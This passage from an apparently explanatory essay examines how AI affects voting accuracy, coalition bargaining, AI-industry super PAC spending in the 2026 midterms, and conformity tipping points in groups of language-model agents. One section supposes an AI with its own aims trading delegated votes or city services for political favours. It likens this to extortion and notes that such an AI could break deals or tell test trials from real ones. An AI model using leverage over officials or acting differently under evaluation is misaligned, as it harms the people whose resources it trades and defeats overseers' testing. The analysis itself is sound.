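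That small increase matters because it applies to every pair of voters, and 101 voters form 5,050 pairs. The effective number of voters is the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary by the same amount:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

For 101 voters with γ = 0.1, this is 101 ÷ 11, or about nine. With the same γ, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent voters, and no electorate can be equivalent to more than 1/γ.

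| Correlation γ | 101 voters are worth | 40,000 voters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A majority of nine independent voters is right about 73% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 independent voters. But the formula only matches the spread of the vote share, and the majority's accuracy also depends on how the voters come to share their errors. In Karge's *Bridging Dependence* (2026), each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise decides alone. If the leader is right 60% of the time, like the voters, the correlation is π², so at γ = 0.1 voters copy the leader about 32% of the time. When the leader is right, 101 such voters almost always produce a correct majority. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right only 41% of the time, and the majority is right about 3% of the time. Overall, the majority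 is right 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 3%, or about 61% of the time, compared with 60% for a single voter.

If voters copy the leader less than one-sixth of the time, more than half of them are still right on average when the leader is wrong, so a large enough electorate will overrule the leader. If they copy more often than that, the electorate will repeat the leader's mistakes. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves more generally that shared causes of error leave a risk that extra votes cannot remove if, and only if, those causes can push voters' chance of being right below 50%.

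An AI that many voters consult acts as an opinion leader, though it may be much more accurate than the voters. Suppose that everyone in the group of 101 follows an AI that is right 90% of the time. Each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%. Each voter has a good reason to ask the AI, even though the group would do better if nobody did. In a referendum with 40,000 voters, about 6,700 who always followed the AI would be enough to make the result wrong whenever the AI was wrong.

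### How often language models err together

Voters who use different chatbots may still make the same mistakes, because different models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

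Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers seem right to almost anyone. But shared errors also matter in practice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, tested 15 models on legal questions and took the majority answer. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the others often outvoted it.

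In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models vote on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their joint answer was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

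A committee of AI judges can help even when its members tend to make the same mistakes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges in online retail, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they still outperformed every individual judge.

Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI judges. However, the comparison probably exaggerates how independent the humans were. The test treated the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct, so a mistake shared by most of them would not have counted as a mistake.

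More capable models make fewer mistakes, but copies of the same model share a larger proportion of them. In Beaumaster and Schrater's *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model tried to infer the hidden traits of a teammate in cooperative tasks. The error rate fell from 32% for the weakest model to 11% for the strongest, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. When one copy of the weakest model was wrong, the other two were also wrong half the time, compared with about four-fifths of the time for the strongest. A group would still be better off with the strongest model, but it would gain less from asking several copies.

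Li and Hai's *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) draws on 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected items such as factual claims and computer programs. Running the same model three times and taking the majority barely helped, because the runs made nearly identical errors. For downloadable models from different families, Li and Hai estimated a "latent" correlation of about 0.6, which unlike γ measures how similar the models' underlying judgements are before they become a yes or a no. For models that are right 80% of the time, this corresponds to a γ of about 0.37, close to Kohli's figure. By Li and Hai's formula, even with an unlimited number of such models, the majority would be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model.

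All these researchers gave every model the same questions in the same words. Voters phrase their own questions and mention their own circumstances, so the answers they receive may vary more. The test questions also had known answers, which many political questions lack.

### Questions without a correct answer

The jury theorem applies only when it is clear what counts as a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether closing Mill Street would reduce injuries, but there may be none to whether a quieter street is worth a longer drive. Some critics of jury theorems doubt that political and moral decisions can be correct at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the bigger problem is often that the question is ambiguous. In a presidential election, for example, voters could be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

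On questions of value, the danger of shared AI advice is that people express a narrower range of views. Suppose 300 residents ask the same assistant to help them write to the council, and it advises nearly all of them to mention safety, trade and air quality. A woman whose real concern is that teenagers have nowhere else to meet may leave that out because the suggested letter already sounds complete. The council then learns of only three concerns from 300 letters, even though none of the letters contains a mistake.

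Some evidence supports this kind of narrowing. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. In a political example, Habermolt's agents wrote near-identical openings for different users. But similar output from models doesn't prove that the people who use them come to think alike, since a resident can ignore the suggested letter and write her own.

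Some loss of variety is not harmful. If residents stop believing a false rumour that the bus route will close, their opinions become more alike for a good reason. Researchers would need to measure agreement about facts separately from agreement about priorities. Most disputes involve both, so a single AI could leave residents better informed about injuries while narrowing their debate about how streets should be used.

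### Newspapers and parties

Human voters have never been independent either, because they share newspapers, schools, friends and party loyalties. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that when jurors share the same evidence, the accuracy of their majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows. If the evidence misleads even a careful reader 20% of the time, adding more readers cannot make the majority right more than about 80% of the time.

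A fair assessment of AI therefore compares it with the sources it replaces. Suppose that every voter follows the city's only newspaper, which is right 80% of the time. If they all switch to an AI that is right 90% of the time, the vote becomes more accurate, even though they still all rely on a single source. But suppose the voters are evenly divided among three newspapers, each right 85% of the time and with unrelated errors. The majority is then right whenever at least two of the newspapers are, which is 94% of the time, so switching to the AI makes the vote less accurate.

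Real newspapers also make related errors, so they help less than this example suggests. Still, rival newspapers and parties have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, and people usually know which side they are on. A chatbot's mistake may be noticed less because it appears in thousands of private conversations instead of on a front page. But a company that discovers the mistake can correct it for all its users at once.

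### What would show that AI makes dependence worse

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) sets out three conditions for AI to damage the independence of human forecasts: models must have systematic biases, different models must share them, and people must absorb them. The evidence for the first two is much better than for the third.

Spiro had three older models forecast 568 events from the prediction site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves, because two forecasters who separately give a 70% chance to something that doesn't happen make the same error even if they share no source.

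Spiro tested whether people had absorbed the models' biases by examining human forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the truth, with no detectable additional movement towards the models' answers. This is only weak evidence that AI had no influence, because the test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The "after" forecasts could also date from February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old. And Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy the models, since they outperformed all three.

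Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters had much the same pattern of biases as the models, though this comparison covered only five subject areas. The models may have learned these biases from human writing. If so, AI might reinforce old shared errors more than it creates new ones.

A more direct test would randomly assign people to consult an AI, their usual sources or nothing before they answered policy questions whose answers later became known. If errors were more correlated in the AI group than among people using their usual sources, AI would be making people's errors less independent. To find out whether this harmed decisions, researchers would also have to compare how often each group's majority was right, because the AI might improve individual answers enough to make up for the added correlation.

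Model updates offer another way to test whether a chatbot influences its users' errors. If an update changes the chatbot's errors on some question, and its users' errors change in the same direction while other people's do not, the chatbot is probably the cause. Any effect on elections may still be small, since few people seem to ask chatbots how to vote.

### Remedies and their limits

Consulting several models helps less than their number suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

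People also have to interpret the models' disagreements. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which consulting three AI advisers mostly made people more accurate, but consulting five who split almost evenly brought no detectable gain. Disagreement can be normal even among accurate advisers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two of them dissent 61% of the time. Unanimity can also mislead, because correlated errors make unanimous mistakes more common and people often treat correlated advice as if it were independent.

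Voters could instead form a view before they consult an AI. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a procedure in which a human and an AI judge a case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. The city council could do something similar by recording provisional votes before its members read an AI's briefing. If many votes then changed, members would see how much the briefing mattered and have a reason to check it. But people who decide separately often rely on similar information, and a voter's first opinion adds nothing to the vote if they drop it whenever the AI disagrees. The method would also be much harder to use with 40,000 voters than with nine councillors.

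A higher voting threshold can guard against the more harmful kind of mistake. Li and Hai compared simple majorities with thresholds that reflected how harmful it would be to approve a bad item or reject a good one. Thresholds chosen this way, assuming the models' errors were independent, reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Accounting for correlated errors reduced it only a little further, to 50.77. Correlation also weakens the protection of a strict threshold. Suppose five models each approve a bad proposal 25% of the time. A rule requiring unanimity would approve it 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 25% of the time if they always erred together.

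In a referendum, a higher threshold also favours the status quo. Suppose closing Mill Street requires two-thirds of the vote, and residents who don't follow an AI are right 60% of the time. If the AI wrongly recommends closure, 44% of voters must follow it for the closure to pass, compared with 17% under a simple majority. But if closure is the right choice and nobody consults an AI, only about 60% of residents vote for it, and the street stays open. The higher threshold therefore reduces the risk of a mistaken closure but raises the risk of a mistaken refusal. It also gives any bloc with just over a third of the votes a veto.

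## Coalitions and bargaining power

Voters who all follow the same AI act as a bloc even if they never agreed to, and a bloc can have a larger share of the power than of the votes. How much larger depends on how often other voters need its votes to win.

### Measuring voting power

A coalition is a group of voters or parties that combine their votes to win something none of them could win alone. A member is pivotal if the coalition has enough votes to win with that member but not without it. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures power by how often a member is pivotal. Every possible winning coalition adds one swing for each of its pivotal members, and a member's index is its share of all the swings.

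Suppose three parties have 49, 48 and 3 seats in a chamber where 51 votes make a majority. Any two can win together, and both parties in each pair are pivotal. When all three vote together, none is pivotal, because the other two would still win. Each party therefore has two of the six swings, and the party with 3 seats has as much power as the party with 49. But if the largest party took two seats from the second-largest, it would have 51 seats and all the power.

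Suppose that three of the nine councillors in the Mill Street case let one AI cast their votes. The AI's bloc is pivotal when two, three or four of the other six councillors are on its side, which can happen in 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 ways. Each of those six is pivotal when exactly four other votes are on her side, which can happen in 5 + 5 = 10 ways, either with the AI's bloc and one of the other five councillors or with four of those five and not the bloc.

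total swings = 50 + 6 × 10 = 110

AI bloc's share = 50 ÷ 110 = 45%

The bloc has a third of the votes but about 45% of the power.

Whether the three councillors benefit depends on how the AI decides their votes. When all nine councillors vote separately, each is pivotal in 70 of the 256 ways the other eight could vote, or 27% of the time. When the three vote as a bloc, the bloc is pivotal 78% of the time (50 of 64 cases), and each councillor outside it only 16% (10 of 64). If the AI casts all three votes the way most of the three want, each of them settles the bloc's vote half the time and is therefore pivotal 39% of the time. They gain at the expense of the other six, who then have a reason to form their own bloc. If the AI follows its own judgement instead, the three councillors have no say, and whoever controls the AI holds the bloc's power.

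These figures treat every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true in politics. If the parties with 49 and 48 seats refused to work together, only two winning coalitions would remain. The smallest party would be in both, and its share of the swings would rise from a third to a half.

### Advising a party or brokering a deal

An AI could enter a coalition by advising a party on its offers, by brokering a text that several parties accept, or by becoming a partner because it controls something the others need.

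An adviser could help the leader of the 3-seat party decide what to demand from each larger party. It could compare manifestos and look for trades, such as giving way on parking charges, which matter little to her voters, in return for a night bus. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) cites a large negotiation contest as part of the evidence that AI agents bargain competently, though in commercial settings rather than between parties. There is a risk if all three parties use the same company's assistant, because the company may hold a record of the lowest offer each would accept. Even if nothing leaks, a party could ask its own copy of the assistant what it would advise a rival to accept, and the answer might be close to the advice the rival received.

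An AI that mediates among citizens usually looks for a text that almost everyone can accept, but one that brokers a coalition needs only a majority. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) simulated such a broker in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*. Each simulated agent started alone, with an ideal sentence about how to deal with global warming. In each round, the broker picked two groups and proposed a compromise of at most 15 words. Agents usually joined if the compromise was closer in meaning to their ideal than the status quo was. The process stopped once one group contained a majority of the agents.

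A majority formed after 4.8 rounds on average when a language model wrote ten possible compromises per round and software chose the one closest to the average of the two groups' positions. It took 7.5 rounds with only one possible compromise per round, and 41.8 with random sentences. But the broker knew what every agent really wanted. A real party that expects the broker to choose a compromise near the average has a reason to exaggerate its demands, and Briman and colleagues left such behaviour for later work. Some simulations produced no majority within 10,000 rounds. This happened when agents never accepted anything worse than the status quo and groups let members leave only if enough of the group approved, a rule that resembles party discipline.

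A broker also has power over who ends up in the majority. In an example from Briman and colleagues, any two of three agents are enough to win. The broker offers a compromise to B and C, both accept, and A is left out. Yet A and B would also have preferred a text halfway between their positions to the status quo. The broker determines the majority by choosing whom to approach first, even though its proposal is fair to both B and C.

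The model behind a broker may favour some parties too. In early tests for Digital Pantheon, an AI broker with no party-specific training favoured moderate parties, even when the researchers told it each party's voting power. Van Mulders and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which models leaned towards the dominant party's position. These biases would help different parties, so negotiators would need to test the particular model before accepting it as a broker.

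### Simulating the Flemish coalition talks of 2019

Digital Pantheon simulates the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Van Mulders and colleagues trained versions of one language model on the manifestos of the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld, the three parties that later governed together. The training rewarded partisan answers over neutral ones, because ordinary chatbots tend to drift towards agreement. These models negotiated 22 policy areas over four rounds, while a broker drafted the agreement. The broker used N-VA's version of the model, since the largest party normally leads such talks, but was instructed to be neutral.

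Three runs of the simulation produced 2,629 policy measures. Another AI then traced where each measure came from and looked for it in the real coalition agreement.

| Origin of the measure | Share of all measures | Fully in the real agreement | Partly in it | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manifesto, unchanged | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| A manifesto, weakened | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
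| A mix of different proposals | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| An agent's opening position, but no manifesto | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| Invented during the talks | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |
| All measures | 100% | 9.9% | 35.9% | 54.2% |

Fewer than one in ten of the draft's measures fully matched the real agreement. More than a fifth were promises no party had made, such as spending 1.15% of national product on education. A party that used the draft in real talks would first have to remove those promises.

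The matches are also weaker evidence of realistic bargaining than they seem. Parties that enter government usually carry out part of their manifestos, so a simple list of their promises would also match some of the agreement. The study doesn't compare its results with such a list. The underlying model dates from 2025, so its training data may have included the 2019 agreement. The best evidence that the bargaining added something is that 59% of measures mixing different proposals matched at least partly, compared with 53% of unchanged promises. That gap is small, and human experts have not checked the AI's labels.

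Van Mulders and colleagues also estimated each party's influence by how many of its proposals survived and how intact they were. N-VA had 40% of the influence with 50% of the coalition's 70 seats, CD&V had 32% with 27%, and Open Vld had 28% with 23%. The coalition needed 63 of the parliament's 124 seats, so it would have lost its majority if any party had left, even Open Vld with its 16 seats. This may explain why the simulated influence was more equal than the seats. But the researchers had given the broker every party's Banzhaf index, so it didn't have to work out the smaller parties' bargaining power.

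The simulation also started with the three parties that actually governed, so it couldn't test whether they would have chosen one another. Its agents negotiated only over policy and had no voters or party members who could punish them for a bad deal. A real leader may turn down a good offer because her members would revolt, and manifestos don't record that risk. Such simulations can help a party find overlaps with possible partners before talks begin. To show that the simulations can predict a coalition, researchers would have to publish forecasts before the parties met and include the coalitions that might have formed but did not.

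### An AI as a partner

An AI would be a partner in its own right if it exchanged something it controlled for something it wanted. This is still hypothetical, and it would require an AI with aims of its own. Such an AI could offer votes that people had delegated to it, money from accounts it managed, information about a rival's plans, or services an institution had come to depend on. For example, the traffic system that wants Mill Street open could promise the mayor smooth traffic in the month before an election in return for her opposing the closure.

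In most of these cases, the AI would be trading something that belongs to somebody else. The delegated votes belong to the voters. The traffic system's offer to the mayor is closer to extortion than to a bargain, because the system is asking for a political favour in return for work the city already pays for.

The mayor would also need a reason to believe the promise. Human parties can write down an agreement, leave the government if a partner breaks it, and refuse to deal with that partner again. An AI can't sign an enforceable contract without legal capacity, which the Albanian court said Diella lacks. An AI's developer might retrain or replace it before it could keep its promise.

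The prospect of future deals gives an AI less reason to keep its word if it expects a short life. Suppose that cooperation is worth *b* a month to the AI, that it has a probability *s* of still running a month later, and that breaking its promise would gain it *g* once but end the cooperation. Keeping the promise then pays if

*b* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) > *g*

If developers replace such an AI every six months on average, *s* is 5/6, and the AI gains from breaking any promise if keeping it would mean giving up more than the AI gets from five months of cooperation. For a party that expects to last 50 months, *s* is 0.98, and the limit is 49 months. An AI whose successors shared its aims might behave more like the party, because it would care about deals made after its own replacement.

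The AI could make its promises more credible by delivering first, or by putting votes or money under the control of software that releases them when the other side delivers. People could also test copies of the AI in thousands of trial deals, which no human negotiator would allow. They would learn little from these tests if the AI could tell a trial from a real deal.

An April 2026 experiment suggests that an AI's commitment to a coalition can depend on its instructions. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, had AI agents with different skills form groups in 2,400 trials. They called the result stable if no agent would rather have been in another group. This happened in 41.8% of cases with ordinary instructions, 58.4% when the agents reasoned step by step, and 73.2% when instructions led them through a comparison of the possible groups. In their analysis,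 stability depends mainly on whether agents give the same answer each time, so an agent that consistently prefers the wrong group can still be a stable member. The experiment used models that are now old (GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3) and had them form teams for tasks, whereas political partners would also have reasons to deceive one another.

People might deal with an AI they don't trust. If an AI controlled the 3 seats in the chamber described above, each large party would fear that refusing its terms would hand those votes to the other. The two parties could agree not to bargain with it, much as Belgium's other parties have for decades refused to govern with the far-right Vlaams Belang. But each would be tempted to break the agreement first, and a series of small deals could eventually give the AI lasting power.

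### Campaign groups in the 2026 US midterms

Humans have already formed coalitions to influence how governments treat AI. Companies, investors and campaigners choose these coalitions' aims and provide the money, so this is different from an AI bargaining for itself. Even if a group uses AI to make its adverts, the AI is only a tool. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) compares the industry's political spending with that of oil and drug companies.

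Most of the money went through super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, describes the main ones and their results:

| Group | Who is behind it | Aim | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
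| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for the leading developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | Make the industry's money a liability for candidates | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic campaigners | The same | All six candidates it opposed lost |

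Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. The industry side spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that counted $79 million across 68 seats. Both totals are far below the $180 million that Campaign Legal Center says AI companies and their leaders gave to political groups, partly because the groups had not spent everything they received. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also barred a nonprofit linked to Public First from using its donations on elections.

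AI companies or their leaders thus funded both sides. Leading the Future's backers argue that regulation protects established companies, and a critic could add that Anthropic can afford to comply with rules that would burden smaller rivals. Public First's supporters say that advanced AI could be catastrophic without such rules. A donor could believe this and also benefit commercially, so we can't infer the motive from the spending alone.

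The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future may have helped keep Bores out of Congress, but Lasher was no friendlier to its position. He had also campaigned on AI safety, and Hashim and Irwin (2026) note in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

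After the primaries, the two networks largely avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election seats. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Giving money to a sure winner may still buy gratitude, but it doesn't change who wins, so a group's win rate is a poor measure of its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

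In its biggest competitive race, Leading the Future's network supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Estimates of its spending there range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." A separate pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republicans who lost Senate races in Maine, Michigan and Iowa.

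Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so the results don't show that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money. Public First supported candidates of both parties for the same cause. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered more than the source of the money. The perfect records of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are also less impressive than they look, because both groups opposed the Republican senator Jon Husted, and their 11 victories therefore involved only ten candidates, nine of them Republicans.

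Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favourable to AI. To show that those records caused the losses, Newsweek would need to compare these Republicans with similar ones who won. Local ballot measures on data centres provide clearer evidence, because people were voting on an issue and not a party. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 measures, although someone who opposes a nearby data centre may have no view on how governments should regulate AI models.

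These losses could still weaken the industry's bargaining position. A super PAC can influence a legislator without spending anything if she fears it will fund her opponent. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage came from this fear, and that their defeats have reduced it. Leading the Future adopted a similar strategy, so its losses may make its threats less effective too.

Opponents also tried to make its support a political liability. Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*, a campaign page, describes a coalition of more than 50 organisations that asks politicians to refuse the group's money. Such a pledge works like the parties' joint refusal to bargain with an AI, because a candidate gives up less by refusing if her rivals refuse too. Pressure also came from inside the industry. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after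 a backlash from OpenAI's staff, who have bargaining power because the company needs them.

Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election and said it would campaign again in 2028. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists AI companies' influence among the developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI. It classes this influence as reversible, unlike the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Voters can help reverse that influence if they know who is paying for it. Super PACs must name their donors, but companies can also give to nonprofit groups that spend money on elections without disclosing their donors.

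## Public opinion as a system with feedback

The experiments on persuasion measured how far a conversation moves one person. Multiplying that effect by the number of conversations gives the effect on an electorate only if the people who change their minds influence nobody else. In one version of the Mill Street referendum, a campaign's chatbot won over 40 voters. Suppose that each convert persuades half another voter on average, each of those persuades half a voter more, and so on. The total is then 40 + 20 + 10 + …, which comes to 80. More generally, if each convert produces *r* further converts,

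total converts = 40 ÷ (1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.9 the total is 400. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows until the campaign runs out of people to convert. If the campaign provokes a backlash and *r* is −0.5, the total is only about 27. The persuasion experiments help estimate the 40 initial converts, but they didn't measure *r*.

Groups of AI agents also behave differently from their individual members. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction between agents could amplify a model's bias, override it, or create a bias that the model didn't show alone.

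### Conformity, committed agents and tipping points

Conformity is the tendency to adopt an opinion because others hold it. Suppose every resident of a large town talks to three random people each evening and adopts the majority view among them. If a share *y* of the town supports closing Mill Street, the chance that at least two of the three support it is 3*y*² − 2*y*³. Support of 40% therefore falls to 35% after one evening and 28% after two, and eventually disappears.

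Committed agents are people who hold one opinion whatever the others do. If a share *c* of the town is committed to closure, support on the next evening is

*y*′ = *c* + (1 − *c*)(3*y*² − 2*y*³)

Suppose that only the committed residents support closure at first. If they make up 10% of the town, total support climbs to one-sixth and stops there. If they make up 12%, support grows until everyone is in favour. The tipping point is one-ninth, or about 11.1%.

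Just above the tipping point, the change is slow for a long time and then sudden. With 12% committed, support is 26% after ten evenings and 36% after twenty. It passes half on the 25th evening, and nearly everyone supports closure by the 31st. A pollster on the twentieth evening would have reported that the campaign was losing badly. If the committed residents left town after the 31st evening, opinion would not swing back, because the remaining residents would meet only supporters.

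The one-ninth figure depends on the rule residents follow. If they copied one random person instead of the majority of three, there would be no tipping point, and even a tiny committed group would eventually win over the whole town.

### A tipping point in human groups

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether real people behave like this. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants worked in random pairs. Both members of a pair saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they didn't. They saw only their own pair's answers and didn't know how large the group was. Each group soon settled on a single name, and the researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

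In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted it, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Ten groups are enough to show that this game has a tipping point between 21%, the largest share that failed, and 25%, the smallest that succeeded. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% figure is not universal. In their model, people choose the name that has worked best for them in recent rounds, and the model matches participants' behavior when people remember about 12 rounds. The threshold rises with the length of people's memory, but it stays well below half even when they remember more than 100 rounds.

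### Nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on AI agents. They formed groups of 50 agents that all used the same language model and gave them two opposing opinions to choose from, such as "globalism" and "nationalism" or "cats" and "dogs". At each step, one random agent saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose which of the two to support. The agents gave no arguments, kept no memory, and weren't told which opinion they had held before.

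The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. They described the state of a group by its balance of opinion *m*, the number of agents supporting the first opinion minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. An even split gives 0, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. For almost all models and pairs, one rule closely matched the probability that an agent would choose the first opinion:

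P(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, β measures conformity, and *h* measures the model's bias towards the first opinion. Suppose an agent without bias sees a 60–40 split. If β is 2, it joins the majority 69% of the time, so the majority grows. If β is 0.5, it joins the majority only 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks.

Some groups could settle on either side of an issue, depending on where they started. When agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always settled on self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started out favoring biological sex classification, some groups settled on that and others on self-identification. When 45 did, nearly every group stayed with biological sex classification. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B always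 settled on self-identification. On energy, the Gemma agents always came to prefer renewables to fossil fuels, however few supported renewables at first.

De Marzo and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to describe a group settling on the opinion it would have rejected if opinion had started evenly split. Despite the name, the outcome can be harmless, as when a group that would normally choose cats settles on dogs. The experiment shows that conformity can override a model's preference, whether or not that preference is good.

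### Why a group can have two stable states

A group stops changing when the balance its members see matches the balance of their replies. A share P(*m*) of the agents choose the first opinion and the rest choose the second, so the balance of replies is 2P(*m*) − 1. A steady state must therefore satisfy

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]

On a graph, the steady states lie where the S-curve crosses the diagonal. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the diagonal and crosses it only once, so the group always ends up in the same steady state. If β is above 1, there can be three crossings. The outer two are stable, and the middle one separates groups that drift towards one opinion from groups that drift towards the other.

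A stronger bias shifts the curve sideways until one of the stable states disappears. Just before it does, the curve only touches the diagonal, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve at a steady state is β(1 − *m*²), which gives

β(1 − *m*²) = 1, so |*m*| = √(1 − 1/β)

Putting this value back into the steady-state equation gives the largest bias that still allows two stable states:

*h*c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

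where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. With a bias just below that, an agent that sees an even split chooses its preferred opinion 74% of the time. Yet a group of such agents can remain stuck on the other opinion, because each of them sees a large majority for it.

To test this boundary, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents on the less preferred side, using 20 random pairs of opinions for each model. The formula correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that moved back to the preferred side. Two stable states were possible for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with a ChatGPT model. The Gemini and ChatGPT models were small versions from 2025 that ran with little or no reasoning, so these percentages may not apply to current models. Larger models in the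 same family tended to conform more, which could make the problem worse as models improve. The S-shaped rule held for five wordings of the prompt and for groups of 20 to 500 agents, though rewording the prompt could move some pairs across the boundary.

### How committed agents tip a group

Suppose that there are *z* committed agents for every ordinary one, all supporting the first opinion. The ordinary agents then respond to a combined balance *M*:

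*M* = (*m* + *z*) ÷ (1 + *z*), where *m* = tanh[β(*M* + *h*)]

The table shows what happens to 100 ordinary agents with β = 2 and no bias that start out supporting the second opinion.

| Committed agents | Ordinary agents who still hold the old opinion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98 |
| 10 | 95 |
| 18 | 87 |
| 19 | 2 |
| 0 again, after the group has tipped | 2 |

The first 18 committed agents win over only about 11 others, but adding a nineteenth tips the group to the new opinion. These figures are averages, so a real group of 100 could tip slightly earlier or later by chance. A bias of 0.1 towards the old opinion raises the number of committed agents needed to about 28, and the same bias towards the new opinion lowers it to about 11.

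The last row shows how a group can stay tipped after the committed agents leave. Each ordinary agent now sees about 97 others supporting the new opinion, which is enough for it to keep that opinion too. The agents don't remember the campaign, but it still affects them through the list of opinions they all read. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis, as when iron stays magnetised after the magnet is removed.

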